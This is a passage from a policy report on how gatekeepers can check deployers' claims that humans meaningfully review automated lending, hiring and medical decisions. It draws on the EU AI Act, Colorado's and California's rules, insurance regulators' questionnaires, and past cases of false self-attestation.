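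The provider makes the assessment, so it can be wrong when a deployer uses the system for something else. If a lender used a tool sold for sorting documents to refuse loans based on its categories, the Act would treat the lender as the provider of a high-risk system. The lender would then have a provider's duties as well as the deployer's duty to assign competent reviewers. But the database would still show only what the original provider had said about sorting documents.

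### California's threshold and Colorado's

California and Colorado both have rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them. California's rules apply when a business uses ADMT to replace or substantially replace human decisions, which means making a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

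The fictional employer is outside California's rules if its hiring managers meet all three conditions, including for the 9,500 people they never interviewed. A manager who glances at a red score without analysing any other information does not meet them. But the employer itself decides whether its managers meet the conditions. If it decides that they do, it sends no notice, and an applicant has no reason to question the decision.

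Colorado first passed a more ambitious law, SB 24-205, in 2024. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It never took effect. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026 and passed it within nine days, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the law firm Proskauer. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* reports that the new law dropped the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. The new law mostly requires that people be told about the technology and given certain rights after a bad outcome.

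The remaining duties in SB 26-189 apply to ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Businesses above a size or data threshold, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
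| Areas | Lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare | The same, plus insurance, essential government services and public benefits |
| How much the software must do | Replace or substantially replace a human decision | Materially influence a decision |
| Effect of a person deciding | Outside the rules if the person meets the three conditions | Still inside if the output mattered |
| What people get | Notice before use, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | General notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, correction of data and human review |

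The difference is large for a deployer whose human review is real but hurried. Suppose a manager in California and another in Colorado each read a CV for three minutes, then reject the applicant mainly because of a low score. The California manager looked at other information and could have decided differently, so the employer can fairly argue that a person was involved. In Colorado, the score still influenced the decision despite the manager's involvement.

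### How Colorado's presumption works

Nobody can see whether a score influenced a manager, so the legislature let the Attorney General write presumptions about when it had. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions. One would have treated an output as a minor factor only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The other would have let a deployer call an output minor if other factors had played a significantly larger role. Both presumed that the output had influenced the decision if the decision maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it.

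The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2 in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If the deployer reviewed an output such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person "before or during the decision-making process", the rule presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. A manager who saw a score therefore cannot simply say that it made no difference.

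The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information apart from the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, had the authority to conduct their own review, and understood the subject well enough. A decision that went against the output is also evidence. The time requirement, which was on neither August list, is a valuable addition because the deployer has to pay staff for the time they spend reviewing, while it can grant them authority simply by writing it into a job description.

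Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. In its example, a manager interviews all the candidates and studies samples of their work, but also sees how the AI scored them. The rule still presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without considering anything else, the employer has no rebuttal. Staney quotes the employment law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

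For the fictional employer, the answer seems to vary by applicant. The employer could produce interview notes for the 500 people it met, but for most of the other 9,500 it would have only a score, a rejection and perhaps a record that someone opened the dashboard. If the software kept those people from getting an interview, the employer should assume that the law covers its use.

One of the August versions also listed as evidence an independent judgment that the decision maker recorded before the output became available. This is more convincing than a record of time spent, because a score cannot influence a judgment already written down. It also takes more work, since the manager can no longer use the score to decide whose application to read. An employer that bought the software to avoid reading 10,000 applications will not want to do this.

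Even good rebuttal evidence supports only part of what deployers usually claim. It can show that a person with time, authority and knowledge looked at the file, but not that they would have noticed a wrong score. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on a file and then accepts the score out of automation bias leaves much the same record as one who reaches the same conclusion independently.

If the presumption stands, the employer must send a rejected candidate an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days, answer a request for more information within 15 days, and complete a human review within 45 days if the candidate asks for one. Colorado separately defines what makes that later review meaningful. For many employers, these duties may be cheaper than documenting an independent judgment on every applicant. If so, the presumption will mainly lead employers to admit that the law covers them,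 and candidates will at least find out that software played a part.

### What business and consumer groups object to

Business groups opposed the presumption throughout the drafting. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft, which still presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the two were consistent. The Chamber argued that this confused correlation with causation. It said a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so employers would have less reason to pay for human review at all.

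The first half of that argument is right. If a score is correct nine times in ten and the reviewer never makes a mistake, the two will agree nine times in ten, so agreement is almost no evidence of whether the reviewer was thinking. In the text Staney quotes, the presumption arises once the reviewer has seen the output, and a decision that contradicts the output counts in the deployer's favour. A deployer therefore still has more to prove when the reviewer agrees with the output than when the reviewer disagrees. The second half is weaker, because an independent review rebuts the presumption, and an employer that pays for one loses its benefit only if it keeps no record of the review.

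The technology industry group CCIA (2026) asked Colorado for the opposite presumption, that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a human keeps full decision authority, even if that person refers to the output. It pointed to California's higher threshold. The presumption would be simple to apply and would spare a manager who asks a chatbot a question about a CV. It would also have excused the hiring manager in the ICO's case study, who had full authority over the red-rated candidates and rejected them at a glance.

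SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked Colorado to recognise that software that selects cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is reasonable for a tool that flags unusual applications for an officer to examine more closely, because the officer still has to decide and the applicant gets more attention than they otherwise would. It is much less reasonable for software that sends 500 of 10,000 applicants to a manager, because the software has already decided about the other 9,500. SB 26-189 excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review, so deployers will have an incentive to describe ranking as routing.

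The Chamber also wanted Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people. If a college rejects everyone below a published grade average, the software that applies the rule has no discretion. But if the college rejects every applicant whose AI score is below 70, the model's scoring determines who is rejected, even though a person chose the cut-off.

Consumer groups, by contrast, objected that the law and the draft rules were too lenient. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking Colorado to close loopholes in the law. At the October hearing, EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

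Their concern is well founded even if the presumption itself is sound, because a deployer doesn't have to submit its rebuttal to anyone in advance. It can decide for itself that it could rebut the presumption and send no notices. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and he would first need a reason to ask about the deployer's process. Once he asks, Colorado's rule works better than New York City's, because an employer that cannot produce evidence of its review fails to rebut the presumption, whereas in New York the city would have to show how much weight the score carried. But both laws depend on somebody asking, and Colorado has no equivalent of the EU's register to help identify whom to ask.

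### When Colorado's rules will matter

Colorado's rules were adopted but not yet final when Staney wrote on 3 December, and for now nobody can enforce them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and in April 2026 xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General jointly asked for a pause. The order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers any law that replaced the 2024 law in that legislative session. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the rules' final adoption. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, the deadline is 17 December, so enforcement is very unlikely to begin when the law takes effect on 1 January.

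According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state cannot later investigate or penalise violations that occur before the pause ends. An employer that keeps no evidence of its reviews this winter therefore cannot be investigated or penalised for that under this law, even if the court upholds it. Once enforcement starts, deployers will generally have 60 days to fix a violation, and the law gives rejected candidates no new right to sue.

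Business groups wanted more certainty than this. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups objected to the tight timetable. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The Attorney General's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer does not bind the office later. A year's delay is harder to justify for an employer that already claims its managers make the decisions, because it should have some record of them doing so and not need to build something new.

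Other gatekeepers, such as a provider, purchaser or insurer, can act before the court rules. They can ask any deployer that considers itself outside a law for its written reasons and the evidence it would use if a regulator disagreed. For the fictional employer, that evidence would be the files of twenty rejected applicants whom the gatekeeper chooses, including some who never got an interview.

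## Specifying what the reviewer must do

A gatekeeper who obtains the files of twenty rejected applicants needs a specific promise to check them against. If the fictional employer promised only that "a human reviews the output", almost any file is consistent with the promise, including one that a manager opened for four seconds. If the employer promised that a manager reads the CV before every rejection, a single rejection with an unopened CV shows that it broke the promise.

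The law already contains most of the material for a better promise. Together, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 cover reviewers' competence, training and authority, the evidence they consider besides the system's output, their understanding of the system's limits, and their power to stop it. But much of this is written in terms such as "necessary" and "sufficient", and a deployer can claim that its reviewers have the necessary competence about as easily as it can claim to review everything.

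### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

The AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the design must enable them to do. The deployer's duties, set out on the Commission's *Article 26* page, relate more to its staff.

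| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | No explicit duty | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and support |
| Understanding the system's limits | Enable reviewers to understand what it can and cannot do, and to interpret its output | Follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works |
| Automation bias | Enable reviewers to remain aware of it | No explicit duty |
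| Authority | Enable reviewers to disregard, override or reverse an output | Give reviewers the necessary authority |
| Power to stop the system | Enable reviewers to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar | Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| Evidence other than the output | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |

The bottom row shows a serious gap. A well-trained, senior credit officer with the freedom to overrule the score could still decide by looking only at the score, without breaching the wording of either article. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective, but it would have to establish that.

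The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage, than about decisions on loans or jobs. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can check this by looking for two names in the record.

The duty on automation bias is harder to check. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that it falls explicitly on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the officers' workload and working conditions, which also affect how readily they defer to a score. They argue that a provider can't meet the duty just by adding a notice that automation bias exists, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.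 They also argue that deployers share the duty through Article 26's wording on training and support. This reading is sensible, but a lender could point out that Article 26 never mentions the bias.

A breach would be hard to prove in any case, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. The lender can state what its officers open and when, even though it can't prove that they are "aware" of automation bias.

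Deployers also misunderstand which duties are theirs. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes a common belief: "That is the vendor's job". A vendor can supply an override button, but only the lender can authorize its officers to use it.

### Which deployers must assess the impact

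Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do. They must also describe how human oversight will work and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

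The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The fictional lender therefore has to make an assessment, but the fictional employer does not if it is an ordinary private company. The hospital does not have to make one either, even if it is public, because its scan tool is high-risk as a medical device and Article 27 applies only to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

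This means an outside authority receives a description of the lender's review before the review begins. The authority does not have to approve or test the description, so this is still self-attestation. The description is worth having, though, because it commits the lender in writing to a particular process, and another gatekeeper can ask for a copy.

### Who checks, and when

For systems that score borrowers or rank job candidates, the provider assesses whether the design complies before putting the system on the market, and no outside body has to take part. Medical devices follow the procedure in their own legislation, which often involves an outside body. The deployer doesn't need approval for its staffing before it starts using the system. A market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor for a bank's lending, can investigate later. The deployer must cooperate, and it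 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the lender's and the employer's, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as the hospital's scan tool. The regulation also weakened a general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

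When inspectors do come, they may find little about the reviewers. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. Such a log may show a score of 41 at 10:02 without showing whether anybody opened the CV. If a candidate complains eight months later, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law requires keeping it longer. Financial institutions keep their logs under their own sector's rules, and complying with that sector's internal governance rules also meets their duty to monitor the system.

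Inspectors could also check the wrong things. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks and proposes seven for human oversight. An assessor would confirm, for example, that an operator can take control, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and that tamper-evident logs exist. Three of the seven concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out. All seven check processes and features rather than performance, although the paper does propose tests, such as putting the system under extreme load, for other requirements. It describes its list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. The fictional lender could pass every check with four officers who had never changed a decision.

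### What Colorado means by meaningful review

Colorado's law includes the evidence that the EU's articles leave out. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review as review by someone the deployer designates, who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must also meet four conditions:

- They consider the relevant primary evidence that is available.
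- They have training in how to conduct the review.
- They do not default to the system's output.
- They have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it, and the main factors that produced it.

Primary evidence is the most useful of these conditions. At the lender it would include payslips and bank statements, and software can record whether an officer opened them. Training and authority also leave records. It is much harder to establish whether someone "defaults" to the output, because agreement with the score proves little either way. The lender could make this condition checkable by having the officer write a reason that cites a document other than the score.

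The definition also fails to give the reviewer power to stop the system, and the officer who made the original decision could review her own refusal. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reads the draft rules of August 2026 as reinforcing the independence of the review. The definition doesn't mention AI assistance for the reviewer either, although the requirement for primary evidence limits it. If an officer asks a chatbot to summarise the payslips, she has considered a summary rather than the payslips themselves. If she asks it whether the refusal was right, the applicant has received a second automated opinion. A gatekeeper should require the reviewer to reconsider the refusal without AI assistance.

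Colorado requires this kind of review only if the affected person asks for it after an adverse outcome. The lender then has 45 days to complete it. The lender must also keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision, whereas the EU's minimum for logs is six months.

An applicant needs to know what to dispute. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required specific reasons in the notice of refusal. A lender could have cited the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not just its own internal standards. If a score was a main reason, the notice would have had to disclose it. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on the October draft, gives a good example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*.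 A candidate who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve can check the count.

The August draft was less helpful about the reviewer. Its model notice for a student who receives only part of a scholarship states that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The draft also required notices to be accurate, so a false statement would have been a violation, but the student could no more check it than the gatekeeper could check the lender's original claim.

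The right to review is also narrower than it looks. The deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and is the first to judge what is reasonable. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) lists several exemptions. Most hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt except in employment matters, and so are medical devices that the FDA oversees. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination count as compliant. The law therefore gives the fictional hospital's patients no right to a second reading of their scans.

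### Reviewing before the decision or on request

Review on request has advantages. The applicant can point out the mistake and supply a missing document. Under the August draft, the lender could have ignored this information until the applicant requested a review. The officer can also spend longer on each case. If the lender refuses 300 applicants a day and one in ten asks for a review, four officers could spend about an hour on each of the 30 files, compared with about six minutes each if they reviewed all 300.

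But most people may never ask for a review. Suppose again that 15 of the 300 refusals are wrong. If a fifth of those applicants ask for a review and the officers correct every mistake, only three people get their loans. Some of the other twelve will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and others will have assumed that the computer was right. Applicants who are used to being refused may be the least likely to object.

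Some errors give nobody a reason to ask for a review. A borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay has no refusal to contest. A patient whose bleed the software missed does not know there is anything to review, and by the time he does, a second reading may be too late. The hospital therefore needs a radiologist to read every scan, including those the software did not flag, before anyone acts on the software's result.

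Hiring falls somewhere in between. A candidate who asks for a review may win it 45 days later, after the employer has filled all 100 jobs. It is doubtful whether reopening one would be commercially reasonable. California's opt-out or human appeal may not help the candidate either. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that a business uses solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The fictional employer would probably argue that its scoring software fits this exception.

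Johann Laux makes a related distinction in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), between people who take part in making a decision and people who correct it afterwards. A deployer can call either "human review", so its claim should specify which it means. Where errors are hard to undo or hard for the affected person to notice, review on request is a poor substitute for review before the decision. A lender could reasonably use both, with a short check of every recommended refusal and a longer one for anyone who objects.

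### Whether people can do what the rules require

Even a precise rule may require something that people cannot do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that the available evidence suggests people are unable to perform the oversight the policies call for. The requirement then does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for failures that a human reviewer was supposed to catch.

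Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to explain why it should use one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His survey covers what policies require, so it cannot show how well any particular team performs. The evidence on performance comes from other studies, and the lender's officers may do better or worse than the people in them. A private lender also has no voters to approve its plans. But a gatekeeper can impose the central demand on a lender as easily as on a government agency: it must not rely on human review without evidence that its reviewers can do it.

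Laux also accepts that reviewers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes designing institutions on that assumption, as democracies do when they require officials to give reasons, serve limited terms and make many decisions jointly. At the lender, officers could write down their reasons, rotate between types of loan, and have colleagues recheck a sample of their files. Laux and Ruschemeier mention other measures, such as testing people's susceptibility to bias before giving them the job. They also want the EU's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change with the evidence.

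These safeguards should help with laziness and bad incentives. They may help less with automation bias, since a colleague who sees the same score can defer to it too. Laux and Ruschemeier come fairly close to Green when they describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", though they expect legislators to find it too costly to require for every high-risk system. The disagreement that matters to a gatekeeper is over what to do when nobody has run the test. Green has the better argument here, because a list of safeguards without a test result could give a bad system the respectability he warns about. The lender may still have reason to keep its officers. If they catch even five of the 15 wrong refusals each day without adding errors of their own, five people are better off.

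### The lender's claim, rewritten

The lender originally claimed that its four credit officers review every decision. The version below covers the 300 recommended refusals a day and uses invented figures where a real lender would supply its own.

| Statement | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| An officer opens the applicant's file before every refusal letter goes out. | A log with the times of the score, the file opening and the letter, and the officer's name |
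| Every officer who reviews refusals has decided at least 500 loan applications without the software. | Personnel and lending records for each name in the log |
| Before starting, each officer passed a test on the system's known weaknesses, such as irregular income. | Dated test papers, and the provider's instructions that list the weaknesses |
| The officer reads the payslips and bank statements, and gives a reason that cites at least one of them. | A log of documents opened, and the officer's note |
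| An officer can approve a loan against the recommendation without asking anyone. | Software permissions, and past overrides with any later reversal by a manager |
| Any officer can suspend the system for a type of loan, and staff then decide those applications by hand. | The record of the last suspension or drill, with the decisions staff made during it |
| A different officer, without AI assistance, reconsiders any refusal within 45 days of a request. | A register of requests with dates, names and outcomes, and a log of the software used |
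| Officers correct at least 80% of wrong recommended refusals and wrongly change no more than 2% of correct ones. | Results of a test by someone outside the lender |

Each statement can be false while the others are true. A reader can also compare them to find contradictions. For example, if the officers have about six minutes per file and a typical file has forty pages of documents, the statement about payslips and bank statements is probably false, whatever the log shows.

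The last row needs a limit on false overrides as well as a minimum catch rate, because officers could otherwise reach 80% by overturning almost everything. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to reduce automation bias can have this effect, and that it harms both the deployer and the affected people.

The lender and the gatekeeper also have to agree in advance on what counts as wrong. A refusal based on a misread payslip is an easy case. Fairness is harder to judge. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software picks three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's own 80% standard, but a reviewer could still judge the shortlist fair because one more woman would have made the rates equal. If the test includes cases like this, officers will pass or fail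 depending on who marks it.

A lender that has never measured its catch rate should leave the figures in the last row blank. The gatekeeper can then make the test a condition of deployment, which it could not easily do if the lender had guessed 80%.

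## Asking the deployer and penalising false answers

A gatekeeper could turn the lender's eight rewritten statements into a questionnaire and send it to every deployer for very little money. This would still be self-attestation, because the lender would write its own answers. But precise questions make false answers easier to disprove, and a penalty can deter deployers from giving them.

### What existing questionnaires ask

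Insurance regulators in twelve US states spent much of 2026 testing a questionnaire on insurers' use of AI. They developed it through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), where state regulators agree on common rules and examination methods. The participating states describe it in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) as a structured way to review insurers' AI systems and judge whether their governance may be effective. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately, according to NAIC's August minutes and draft (2026). The regulators aimed to consider a final version for adoption in November, after two rounds of public comment. That month California, one of the twelve, was also asking its insurers about their AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input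 on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

The August draft has two versions of its main questions. In the narrative version, an insurer has to discuss any AI that directly affects consumers, including whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. These answers are much more useful together. If an insurer reports that people review its claim denials, but also reports 50,000 claims a month and a claims staff cut by half, the regulator can estimate whether the remaining staff have time for those reviews. The regulators added this guidance between the fourth and fifth drafts, according to the summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, as the questionnaire is now called.

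The checklist version has sixteen items on how the insurer governs its AI, such as staff training, privacy and consumer complaints. For each item, the insurer names a document and page number, which is better than a tick because the regulator can look up the page. But none of the sixteen items is about human review, so an insurer that receives only the checklist can complete it without mentioning its reviewers.

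For each high-risk model, the insurer also states whether the model automates, augments or supports a decision. A model augments a decision if it suggests an answer to the person who decides. Many of the employers in the ICO's study would have written "augment" in good faith. Fortunately, choosing "augment" over "automate" makes little difference, because the regulators treat both kinds of decision as having a direct consumer impact. An insurer therefore can't avoid the questions by saying it has human reviewers, as an employer may be able to do under New York City's hiring law. According to the minutes in NAIC (2025), Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, did not want to limit the questionnaire to autonomous decisions because AI may still influence human ones.

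Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August 2026 that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. Most companies tell him this in conversation. He has not seen much documentation, though AM Best has no formal process for collecting it. He suggested that a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process.

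It is good to ask the company for an example of a recommendation its officers overturned, but the company should not choose the example. The fictional lender refuses about 75,000 people a year. If its officers overturned one recommendation and approved all the others without reading them, it could still supply that one as its example. The gatekeeper should pick a week and ask for every recommendation the officers changed that week.

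Oregon's state government has a less demanding form for its own agencies. *Human in the loop documentation* (State of Oregon, 2026) requires an agency to set out what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." In many cases, sending a document or closing a ticket is enough to show approval. The agency keeps a log of the reviews only "if deemed appropriate".

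This is reasonable for the low-risk internal work in Oregon's example. For higher-risk uses, the state requires more detailed review and concrete safeguards, but the form leaves these to the agency. At the lender, a closed ticket would not show that an officer had reviewed the application, since an officer who refuses applicants without reading their files also closes the ticket. She may also be comfortable taking responsibility for mistakes that nobody will trace to her.

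Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a non-binding guide to human oversight under the EU's AI Act, which includes a self-assessment questionnaire (AESIA, 2025). The guide gives two conditions for effective oversight: a human must be present at some point in the process, and people must be able to interpret the system's reasoning and results. A company can easily answer yes to the first, because even the hiring manager who glances at red scores before rejecting the candidates is present. The guide also lists forced errors as a way to keep reviewers aware. A gatekeeper could ask a better question based on this, such as when the company last forced an error and what its reviewers did.

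| Question | Who asks it | What the deployer must give |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a human in the loop? | US insurance regulators (narrative) | A yes or no, with a description |
| Did you cut staff when you introduced the system? | US insurance regulators (narrative) | An answer that payroll records could contradict |
| Where do your policies cover staff training? | US insurance regulators (checklist) | A document and page number |
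| Does the model automate, augment or support decisions? | US insurance regulators (high-risk models) | One word |
| Who may review the output, and who approves it? | Oregon | Written requirements |
| Who reviewed what? | Oregon | A log, if the agency thinks it appropriate |

Only the last row concerns a record of actual reviews, and Oregon makes it optional. A gatekeeper could do better by asking the lender how many refusals its officers reviewed last month, how many hours it paid them to do this, and how many recommendations they changed. It could also ask for the log behind these figures. To lie, a lender would have to invent several numbers that were consistent with one another and with its payroll.

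A deployer may give a wrong answer without lying, because it lacks the information to answer correctly. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on questions for companies that build recruitment software on another company's general-purpose model. They warn that the builder may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's provider, and that the employer may then struggle to oversee the software. A questionnaire should therefore let a deployer answer that it doesn't know, because an employer that must answer yes or no when asked whether its managers understand the model's limits will probably say yes.

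### What happened when someone checked

The US government used to base its public star ratings of nursing homes partly on staffing levels that the homes reported themselves. These figures covered the two weeks before an inspection. In 2018 the government switched to payroll records for every day of the year. Kaiser Health News analysed the new figures that July and found lower staffing at seven in ten homes, with an average decrease of 12%. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) found that staffing rose around inspections and was lower at weekends.

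Dishonesty doesn't explain all of the difference. A home could accurately report two unusually good weeks, and payroll records miss unpaid overtime. But nearly every home was in the data, so the result doesn't depend on which ones investigators caught. The lender's officers are on a payroll too, and a gatekeeper could compare their paid hours with the number of files they supposedly read. That comparison could disprove the lender's claim but not confirm it, because an officer can be paid for a full day at her desk without reading any files.

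Doctors' claims about electronic health records were somewhat more reliable. From 2011, Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, paid bonuses to doctors who attested that they met a list of measures for "meaningful use" of such records. The US health department's inspector general examined a random sample of 100 recipients and reported in 2017 that 14 should not have received their payments, mainly because they could not support what they had attested. The inspector general estimated from this sample that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million out of about $6.1 billion.

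With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 8% and 22% of recipients. Some of the 14 may also have used their records as they claimed but not kept the proof. Even so, a random sample lets a gatekeeper estimate how many people answered correctly, which a list of scandals can't do. Claims about human review would probably fare worse, because record software can count the prescriptions a doctor enters but not how often an officer thought about a file.

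The defence contractor MORSECORP's self-assessment was much further from the truth. Its contracts with the US Army and Air Force required it to implement a standard set of security controls, on which contractors score themselves from -203 to 110. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the score was -142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

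MORSECORP admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025. It also admitted that from January 2018 to January 2021 it had lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, although its contracts required one. The Army could have discovered this by asking for the plans, and would have learned more that way than from a score the company had calculated for itself.

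MORSECORP's head of security sued the company in January 2023 under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its own score after an outsider had given it a lower one. A provider or purchaser could put a similar duty in its contract, requiring a deployer that learns its answer is wrong to correct it within, for instance, 30 days.

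MORSECORP's case became public because somebody with access to the evidence was willing to sue, so it doesn't show how common false scores are. Contractors with accurate scores don't appear in the Justice Department's press releases, and neither do those whose false scores nobody reported. Insiders may also be less likely to come forward about human review. The head of security could report that the company had neglected its controls, but a credit officer who approves recommendations unread would have to report her own misconduct.

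### Penalties for false claims about AI

US authorities have punished false statements about AI, but many of these cases involve companies that exaggerated how much they had automated. White & Case (2025) describes criminal and civil cases over products that companies advertised as automated, but which did not exist or needed significant human work. In April 2025, for example, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. The prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

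The companies in these cases hid people who were doing the work. A deployer that falsely claims human review is pretending that people do work they don't, which would be harder to prove. A hidden workforce has wages, contracts and members who can testify, and investors who lose money have a strong reason to complain. Credit officers who read nothing also have wages and contracts, so those records would not show that the lender's claim was false. The best evidence would be in logs that the lender may not have kept, and the applicants it harmed would not know that anything was wrong.

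Other cases concern how well a product works. The Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024 over the accuracy of its AI products for healthcare, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Air AI over claims that its software could replace customer service staff and make its buyers large sums of money. CFO Dive reports that this case has also ended in a settlement. A company that falsely promises its customers human review could be misleading them in much the same way, though neither case was about human review.

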